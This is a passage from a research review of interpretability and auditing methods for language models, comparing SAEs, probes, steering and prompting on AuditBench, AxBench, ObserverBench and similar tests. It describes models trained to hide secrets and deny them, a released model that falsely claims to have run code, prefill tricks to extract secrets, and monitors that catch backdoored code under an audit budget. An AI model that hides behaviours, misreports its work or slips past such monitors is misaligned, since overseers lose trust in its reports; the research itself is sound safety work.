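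Agents also used their tools poorly. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, they never tried it. When they prefilled the model's response, they often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. Generating the prompts automatically avoided these mistakes, which helps to explain why the same techniques worked much better that way.

Some tools hurt the agent's performance by distracting it. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued instead of its own leads. Agents with summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as chat-only agents, and missed some behaviours that ordinary chat would have revealed. For example, the chat-only agent found the model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits, but the agent with summaries found it in 37.

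Part of the gap therefore comes from the agent's shortcomings, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it may narrow as agents improve. But a stronger agent may not close it. Claude Opus 4.8 was no better at predicting the effects of edited prompts when Karvonen and colleagues gave it similar white-box tools.

### Secrets, and how much questioning to allow

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested tools on narrower secrets. One type of model gives hints about a word it must not say. A second follows instructions in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters, but won't reveal what they mean. A third tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it. A small language model had to guess each secret from a single exchange, with or without extra information.

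When the auditor asked directly, prefilling the response with words such as "My secret is:" exposed the encoded instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time. SAEs and the logit lens also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain nothing relevant. On ordinary requests, where the model did need the secret, most of the white-box tools clearly helped. They usually didn't help when applied to the original model, before the secret was planted, so the useful information came from the training that planted it.

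They also admit that a longer conversation might have revealed the secrets without any of these techniques. Pando controls for this elicitation confounder by limiting the questioning, while AuditBench compares each tool with an agent that can chat freely. That comparison stops a tool from getting credit for behaviours the agent finds anyway, such as flattery, but it leaves little room for any tool to improve on the agent's results for those behaviours. Averages over all 14 behaviours can therefore hide a tool's value on the difficult ones.

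The comparison between tools is less even, because the limit of 25,000 tokens applies to what the agent writes, not to what its tools return. A single call for generated prompts can return 100 replies from the model, while an ordinary chat message returns one. Some of the advantage of these tools may come from asking the model many more questions.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave an agent 15 turns to find a bias in a medical model, and each use of a white-box tool took up two turns. They audited 163 models that favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. When the agent questioned a model without white-box tools, its success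 correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

### Are planted behaviours realistic?

A common objection to all these audits is that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them with brief training on one subject, which can leave obvious traces. Szablewski and colleagues cite earlier work in which the average difference between the trained and original models' activations was often enough to reveal the subject. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an early draft, when they trained two of their model types without ordinary chat data and the white-box tools worked unrealistically well on the word-guessing models. They then added ten times as many unrelated examples.

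Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training recipe matters by planting three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven recipes, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under all of them. The tools' success still varied widely. They often did worst when the quirk had been part of the original training data instead of being added afterwards.

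They also trained new student models of a different type on the outputs of the first models. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the first models but 16.3% of the time in the students. Adding unrelated training data did not reliably make models harder to read. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The best results generally required the original model for comparison, which auditors of a frontier model may not have. The models had about a billion parameters, so the effects could differ in size in larger models.

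Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make it an unusual test case. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's and that their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining the models on pairs of better and worse answers improved both measures. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most knowledge and chat ability.

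This complicates Zhong and colleagues' argument that a tool which fails on their simple rules is unlikely to succeed in a real audit, because the damage may have caused some of the failures. But less damaged models are not always easier to interpret. Among the medical models, the J-lens revealed more in those with a racial bias when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less in those with a gender bias when they had kept more of their chat quality. Both results are correlations, so something else about the training could explain them.

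AuditBench has had problems of this kind too. A mistake in the training data caused the first KTO models to continue past the end of their replies and invent the user's next message. The worst-affected model did this in 66.3% of responses on a test designed to provoke it. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. The strength of the planted behaviour also needs checking. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested their own method on seven of the smaller AuditBench models. They first filtered the models by how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with the original Qwen3-14B, using criteria fixed in advance.

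The main argument for planting behaviours is that researchers can count what an audit missed only if they know what was there. Researchers can also make the models more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made with several recipes that produce the behaviour at equal strength. Wang and colleagues propose averaging a trained model's weights with the original's, which repairs much of the damage and can leave the behaviour almost intact. These steps make it harder for a tool to succeed by exploiting one recipe, but they do not show that a planted behaviour resembles a fault that arose by accident.

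### Behaviours nobody planted

Real audits use some of these methods. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic applied its auditing agents to the model, including the investigator with interpretability tools. The investigator found some notable behaviours, but the published assessment describes in detail the findings of a different agent, which worked by holding hundreds of conversations, so it is hard to tell what the internal evidence contributed.

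Kane and colleagues provide a clearer example with a released model, although their method changes the model's weights and doesn't explain how those weights work. They suspected that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't, because an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this. Their own test prompts didn't reveal it. They then trained the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, updating only a small random share of the adjustable parameters. The idea is that a model needs less training to display a tendency openly if it already has that tendency.

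With 5% of the parameters, Qwen's score for fabricated code execution was 64% of its score with all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had looked for and not found. These two are not ideal controls, because safety training might make them harder to learn in any case. A similar test on Gemma-3-27B used harmless controls. Gemma, which is known to express apparent distress in long conversations, learned to do so openly with 5% of the parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to fill its answers with references to birds.

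These behaviours arose without anyone planting them, which answers part of the objection. But the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, so the method can only confirm a suspicion. Kane and colleagues also didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit, where an auditor could spend the same effort searching for prompts.

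## Comparing interpretability tools with ordinary methods

An auditor might have done as well by searching for prompts as by using Kane and colleagues' method, and the same could be true of any interpretability tool that appears to help. Developers can already change a model's behaviour by rewriting its instructions or fine-tuning it, and they can detect a property by training a simple probe on labelled examples. An interpretability tool deserves credit only for what it adds beyond these methods when they get the same data and effort.

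Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, turned this principle into a test that they call the "quiver of arrows". Suppose a developer wants a classifier and has a set $B$ of ordinary ways to train one. The developer tries them all, keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and measures its AUC on separate test data. Then the developer does the same with a new tool $T$ added to the set:

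$$\text{gain} = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(m_{B\cup\{T\}}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(m_B)$$

Here $m_S$ is the method in set $S$ that did best on the validation data. A tool that helps on only a few problems still gets credit for them if the validation data shows which ones. The gain can be negative, because a method sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

Equal effort is harder to enforce than equal data, because researchers tend to spend much more time tuning their own method than the baseline. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team describes being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times, until they looked for a stronger baseline and the improvement disappeared. Methods also differ in how much tuning they need. A prompt has no steering strength to tune, but Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Before You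 Steer* that steering with an SAE feature currently requires a sweep over strengths for each feature. They can partly predict from the SAE's weights which features will need strong steering.

### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of this kind, tests steering and concept detection. Its 500 concepts per task come from the published labels of SAE features for two Gemma models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini helped produce 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept, for less than a cent.

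In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it to mention the concept. Another language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the model just repeat a phrase such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

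In the prompting baseline, a language model writes an instruction, and the researchers put it in front of the user's request. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example in which the instruction is to include references to programming constructs and data structures, and the request is "How can I make a cake?"

In the detection test, each method has to identify the texts that contain the concept. Some of the texts without the concept use a related word in a different sense. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

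| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a new method trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
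| Principal component | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Classifier that counts words | – | 0.914 |

These results show why comparing interpretability methods only with one another is misleading. A paper that compared SAEs only with principal components and linear probes would have reported that SAEs are the best way to steer, even though prompting scored more than five times as high. In detection, counting words does about as well as an SAE feature chosen with labelled examples, and it doesn't require looking inside the model. If the only comparison were with a feature chosen by its label, using labelled examples would look like a huge improvement.

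The linear probe was one of the best detectors and one of the worst ways to steer, so a good score on one task is little evidence of a good score on the other. The results also depended on model size. On the 2-billion-parameter model, LoReFT matched prompting and ReFT-r1 came close at one layer. On the 9-billion-parameter model, prompting improved to about 1.07 and scored well above every other method.

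Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the SAEs' poor performance. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most features either respond to a concept or make the model talk about it, and only a few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled SAE scores on the larger model. SAEs then scored highest among the representation-based methods at one layer and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at the other. If that best method was ReFT-r1, with its original score of 0.630, SAEs scored about 0.57, still roughly half the score for prompting.

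In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead used labelled data to choose features. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and tuned the strength separately for every feature. This way, SAEs came close to LoRA's published score of about 0.6 but still fell short of prompting. The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs, because LoRA's score comes from the original AxBench concepts, while the SAEs were tested on concepts already known to have a good matching feature. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher too.

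Another approach still steers the activations but improves how the intervention is trained. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RePS, which substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. When the task was to stop a model from mentioning a concept, RePS also withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated a written instruction, an advantage the AxBench score doesn't measure. That is a reason to prefer RePS to prompting when a restriction has to withstand hostile users. But RePS learns its intervention from examples of the desired behaviour, as fine-tuning does, so its success depends little on any explanation of how the model works.

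Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, since developers trained these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable for someone studying how concepts are represented, but this training is why a developer who wants the chatbot to behave differently would start with a prompt.

### Classification

SAEs look better suited to detecting a property. If their features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn a coincidence than a probe that uses thousands of numbers, and so should work better on unfamiliar inputs.

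Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in a 2025 post on negative results for SAEs. They trained classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations to recognise users with harmful intent. The training data included harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks and harmless requests about harmful text, such as "How many words are in the following text". They tested the classifiers on other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless requests about harmful text.

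An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features fit it but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, though the team had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

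This linear probe did much better than those of Wang and colleagues, whose accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar datasets of harmful requests. The DeepMind team had removed formatting differences that gave the answer away, and their training data forced the probe to ignore superficial signs of harm. They also reported AUROC, which doesn't change if all the scores shift by the same amount, whereas Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold. How well a plain probe works evidently depends a good deal on how carefully its training data is prepared.

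The team offers several explanations for the SAEs' failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Or the relevant concepts may exist in the model but be missing from the SAE. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it tested only one property. Still, this result and similar findings elsewhere led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

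Kantamneni and colleagues used far more datasets, 113 in all, with tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. They compared SAE classifiers with logistic regression and four other ordinary methods, including small neural networks. With plenty of balanced data, the quiver test selected an SAE classifier on 14 of the datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also didn't help on average when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. In another test, the researchers mislabelled some training examples. Validation data can't be trusted in that case, so they compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

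On unfamiliar inputs, the SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. A person who read the feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", would not have guessed that it was specific to the English phrase.

The same study shows how a weak baseline can produce a positive result. Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers that use every token in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this approach on 60 datasets. When the SAE classifiers and the ordinary probes both read only the last token, the SAEs won 2.2% of the time. Letting only the SAEs read every token raised this to 19.6%. The researchers then added an ordinary probe that could also read every token, using learned attention weights,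 and the SAEs' win rate fell to 8.7%.

### Does a better SAE help more?

Current SAEs may not be good enough yet, and may become useful as their reconstruction improves. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better reconstruction are also more useful. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, with most of the comparisons on Gemma-2-2B. Besides reconstruction, the measures include whether a single feature can detect a concept, whether deleting features removes a bias from a classifier, and whether suppressing features makes the model forget dangerous biology without losing other knowledge.

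SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably score better on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but scored best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. Making an SAE wider improved its reconstruction and the labels of its features, but for most designs it worsened absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature already covers them. For example, a feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on an arbitrary 5% of those words. Absorption happens because training rewards an SAE for using few features.

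SAEBench mostly ranks SAEs against other SAEs. To cover a range of abilities, it includes several tasks on which simpler methods do better. A high rank therefore isn't evidence that a developer should use an SAE.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of the benchmark's measures can give worse scores the longer an SAE trains, and recommends that nobody use them. One is the test of removing a bias from a classifier. Matryoshka SAEs had done well on both, so their lead is less impressive than it looked. Noisy measures would also hide any real link between reconstruction and usefulness. The most reliable measure in the audit was based on the 113 classification datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues had used those datasets to compare eight SAE designs released over about 14 months, and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

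A test on synthetic data avoids noisy measures because the researchers choose the true features. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

### When a better estimate leads to a worse decision

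A tool that beats every baseline at prediction may still not improve the decisions people make with its predictions. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) therefore scores predictions and decisions separately. Each task fixes the model, the information an estimator may read, the available actions, the rule that turns estimates into actions, and the loss assigned to each outcome, so only the estimator varies. The benchmark reports the accuracy of the estimates and the loss caused by the resulting actions.

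These can diverge. Suppose a company lets an AI agent take an action only if the action would expose at most 100 customer records. Two tools estimate how many records an action would expose from the agent's activations, and the company blocks any action with an estimate above 100.

| Action | True number | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 95 | 105 | 85 |
| 3 | 105 | 95 | 115 |
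| 4 | 180 | 180 | 140 |

Tool A is off by 5 records on average and Tool B by 25. But where A is wrong, its estimates fall just on the wrong side of the limit, so the company blocks action 2, which was allowed, and permits action 3, which wasn't. B's errors are larger but never cross the limit, so every decision based on it is right. If the penalty is 1 for wrongly blocking an action and 10 for wrongly permitting one, A's total penalty is 11 and B's is 0. This result depends on the penalties being fixed. If the harm grew with the number of records over the limit, A's mistake on action 3 would matter much less.

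Erramilli proves that when a controller repeatedly edits activations along certain directions, a linear estimator only has to be right at the starting point and along those directions. Even large errors elsewhere don't affect the outcome.

One experiment used the sentence task in which GPT-2 has to name Mary rather than John. The goal was to find a set of attention heads whose removal would lower the model's preference for the right name by a chosen amount. Estimators that allowed for interactions between groups of heads predicted the average effect of a removal better than those that treated heads separately (an error of 0.395 versus 0.486), but using them to select which heads to remove gave no better results (a loss of 1.015 versus 1.016).

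The reason is that an average hides how much the effect varies between prompts. If $Y$ is the effect on a prompt and $t$ is the target, then

$$\mathbb{E}|Y-t| = |\mathbb{E}[Y]-t| + J$$

where $J$ is the extra loss from that variation. A removal that lowers the preference by 1 on every prompt meets a target of 1 exactly. One that lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the rest has the same average but misses by 1 every time.

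An estimator trained to predict the loss itself chose better than one trained on averages. At a target of 1, its loss was 18.5% lower than the other estimator's and 10.9% lower than the loss from leaving the model alone. Erramilli had picked this target after a pilot study suggested it would work. At a target of 0.5, it again beat the other estimator, but its loss was 46% higher than the loss from leaving the model alone. Comparing only interventions would not have shown that this simplest baseline did better.

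The benchmark also has two safety tasks. In one, an assistant receives requests that may exceed its permissions, and the company has the budget to block or review only a fifth of them. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but it treated an unauthorised deletion like an unauthorised read. Multiplying its score by the severity of the request lowered the AUROC to 0.954 but cut the average loss from 3.33 to 2.16. Erramilli later added a comparison that uses the model's own answer instead of its activations. The difference between the model's scores for "block" and "allow", again multiplied by severity, gave a loss of 1.74, almost exactly the lowest possible.

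The other task favours white-box access. A monitor reads programs, about 15 of which contain a hidden backdoor, and can send only 2% of all programs for audit. The table shows how many backdoors were missed on average.

| What the monitor uses | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, after a prompt asking for a verdict | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Linear probe, neutral prompt | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
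| Classifier trained on the model's suspicion scores | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Classifier trained on words and characters | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| The model's suspicion score, simple prompt | 11.9 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| SAE features | – | 9.1 | 12.7 |

A plain linear probe was the best monitor for every model, although the better of the two prompts varied by model. On Gemma and Qwen3.5, but not Qwen2.5, the probe with the worse prompt did worse than the classifier trained on suspicion scores. SAE features did no better than counting words and characters on Gemma and Qwen3.5, though the Qwen3.5 comparison puts them at a slight disadvantage because that SAE came from an earlier version of the model. In a separate test on Qwen2.5, a classifier built on SAE features missed 4.7 backdoors on average, compared with 2.1 for a linear probe on the same layer. Opus did better than Qwen's activation descriptions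 in an earlier test, so a much stronger language model might also spot more of the backdoors just by reading the code. These backdoors were written in advance, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker knew about the probe.

### Repair and debugging

Positive results against a fair baseline are rarer for repair. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which ablating SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues regard such successes as rather niche, since "is a regular expression" is the kind of simple concept an SAE captures well. SAEs were less effective than the baselines at a more serious repair, removing knowledge relevant to bioweapons.

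Orgad and colleagues list further cases, including one in robot learning. Researchers estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed a robot's performance, dropped the harmful ones, and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data. This is a practical gain, but it comes from tracing behaviour back to training data, which doesn't require describing what the network computes.

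SAEs have been more helpful for finding faults in datasets. When the DeepMind team looked at which features best separated their harmful and harmless prompts, one of the best was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team fixed the data, which also improved the linear probe that later beat the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

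### The case for discovery

Defenders of SAEs can reasonably say that most of these comparisons gave the winning methods an unfair advantage. A linear probe needs labelled examples of the property, and a prompt needs someone to name the behaviour. Researchers train an SAE without either, so it might reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for. Wu and colleagues make the same point about AxBench, whose supervised methods all require the concept in advance. The best SAE results on AxBench only weakly support this defence, because Jørgensen and Hansen needed labelled data to choose their features.

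The faulty datasets are the best evidence here for using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because nobody had been looking for question marks or full stops. But an ordinary classifier exposed the same flaw. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran theirs over millions of tokens of unrelated text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The classifier needed labels for human and AI writing, but not for the flaw itself. The SAE was more convenient because its features already had descriptions. It can also list many separate differences between two sets of texts, while a single classifier gives only one direction.

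The SAE had a clearer advantage on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature seemed to activate on ungrammatical text, but its activations conflicted with many of the official labels. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the official label for a quarter of them. Logistic regression had also flagged the mislabelled sentences, and overall it was about as accurate as the feature. But the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because it had never been trained to reproduce the wrong labels.

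Ordinary methods can also serve as baselines for discovering unknown behaviours. In AuditBench, SAE features helped the agent discover one model's scepticism about AI regulation, but automatically generated prompts helped it more. Neither method required anyone to name the behaviour in advance.

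## Chance findings, repeatability and competing explanations

Anyone who searches tens of thousands of SAE features for one that separates two sets of texts will find some that do so by chance. Neuroscientists have had the same problem. In 2009, a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, the team found places in the scan that seemed to respond to the photographs, because they had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

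*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has this weakness too. A circuit, a probe or a feature is an estimate from limited data, so researchers should treat the method that produced it as a statistical estimator. They should report how uncertain the estimate is and test it against an explicit alternative explanation (the null hypothesis), such as that the network has learned nothing relevant. A null model is a system set up so that the null hypothesis is true, like the salmon.

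### Too many tests

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 features for a link with deception, and none is linked. At the 1% significance level, about 100 features will still pass by chance. Now suppose 50 of the features are linked and the test detects 80% of those. The researcher gets 40 real discoveries and still about 100 false ones, so roughly 70% of the features that pass have no link with deception.

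The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here means accepting only p-values below one in a million. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.) The correction keeps the chance of any false discovery below 1%, but it will miss many weaker effects.

Someone who only wants a list of leads can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of the list that is wrong. The usual procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

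$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and $q$ is the share of errors the researcher will tolerate. With 10,000 features and $q$ = 10%, a list of 40 features requires the 40th p-value to be at most 0.0004.

SAE features are often correlated, which complicates these calculations. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a method called knockoffs, using an SAE with 32,000 features as its example. Each feature gets a synthetic counterpart that has the same correlations with the other features but no extra information about the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it scores higher than its counterpart by some margin. The number of counterparts that score higher than their features by the same margin estimates how many discoveries are false.

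### Random networks as controls

These corrections don't help when a pattern is real but has nothing to do with what the model learned. A probe might read the sentiment of a review from a model's activations simply because the activations still contain the words. A suitable null model for this case is a network with the same architecture and random weights. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ such networks and computes

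$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ is the score on random network $b$. With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for a test at the 5% level.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for sentiment on BERT, an older Google language model, did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The third kind predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. For this kind, the random networks kept the trained model's word vectors. Those vectors alone accounted for about 45%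 of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones. The model therefore learns some geography in its layers, but much of what a probe finds was already in the word vectors.

A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. Failure shows only that training those layers did not make the information measurably easier to read.

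SAEs produce similar false positives. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the right words had been marked in new texts. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a different random vector, so that the network couldn't recognise the word.

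This is likely because a random network preserves enough of its input for an SAE to find features that activate on one particular word, and such features are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they counted how many different words activated each feature, which the usual scores don't measure. In the trained model, but not in the random copies, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts.

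*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the SAE instead of the model. One baseline keeps every feature's direction fixed at its random starting value, another fixes the patterns that activate each feature, and a "soft-frozen" baseline lets directions move only slightly from their starting values. On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen baseline scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. It did as well as the trained SAE or better on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without disturbing others.

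This comparison is slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds. "Slightly" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length can still come from training. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some measures. With random directions, the SAE explained 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85%, and scored about 0.6 on RAVEL instead of 0.73. But random directions matched the trained SAE's accuracy of 0.70 at detecting a concept with the single best feature. This is the problem of too many tests again, since a few of the 73,728 features will line up with almost any concept. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not as a verdict on SAEs.

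Tests of usefulness also need null models. In a prediction test, the natural null model is an explanation of the same length and style that belongs to something else. Mayne and colleagues substituted other models' explanations, and Poché and colleagues used a fake explanation for a similar purpose. Without such a control, a gain may come from the extra text or from the predictor attending more closely to the task.

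### Testing a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into formal tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. The test allows anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** after researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
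- **Minimality:** every connection should matter. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, which presumably does nothing, and measure the effect of removing one of its connections. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than that. They apply the Bonferroni correction because they test many connections.

They tried these on six published circuits. Two came from programs compiled with Tracr. Of the other four, one continues repeated text (induction), one completes a Python function's documentation, one names Mary in the "Mary and John" sentences, and one chooses a later year to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

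| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test both come from GPT-2 Small, and the others come from much smaller networks. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the "later year" circuit, and about a fifth from the "Mary and John" circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

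A circuit that fails these tests may still be useful, because the standard is perfection. Two easier tests compare the circuit with random ones. In one, the circuit must be more faithful than 90% of random circuits. To show this at the 5% significance level with a sample of 100 random circuits, it must beat at least 96 of them. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections, so luck is a very poor explanation for their success.

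A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't show a problem, so a bad circuit could pass if it is tested on few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

### Does the finding repeat?

A result can beat every null model and still depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. Researchers can repeat the analysis with another seed, another setting or paraphrased prompts, and measure how well the results agree. For two circuits $A$ and $B$, a common measure is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either:

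$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each circuit has 100 connections and they share 60, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. This score also needs to be compared with the score expected by chance. Two random sets of 100 connections would score about 0.05 in a model with 1,000 connections, but about 0.33 in a model with 200.

SAE features have no fixed order, so researchers must match them between SAEs before comparing them. They usually count a feature as recurring if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the other SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied this rule to both the direction that activates a feature and the direction it writes. In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features recurred with a second seed. In a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M,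 42% did, and about 35% of the features in any one of nine trained SAEs appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear, high-scoring descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found much better agreement. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These SAEs had only 16,384 features, and smaller SAEs tend to be more stable. The matching rule was also looser because it compared only the direction each feature writes. In both studies the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, so agreement between independent teams could be worse.

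Stability also depends on the type of SAE. An older design had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it reconstructed less of the variation in the activations (83%, compared with 89%). More training reduced the share of unstable features, but only to about 8%.

Stability tests can also expose findings that come from a random network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred, although descriptions of the features could still score highly.

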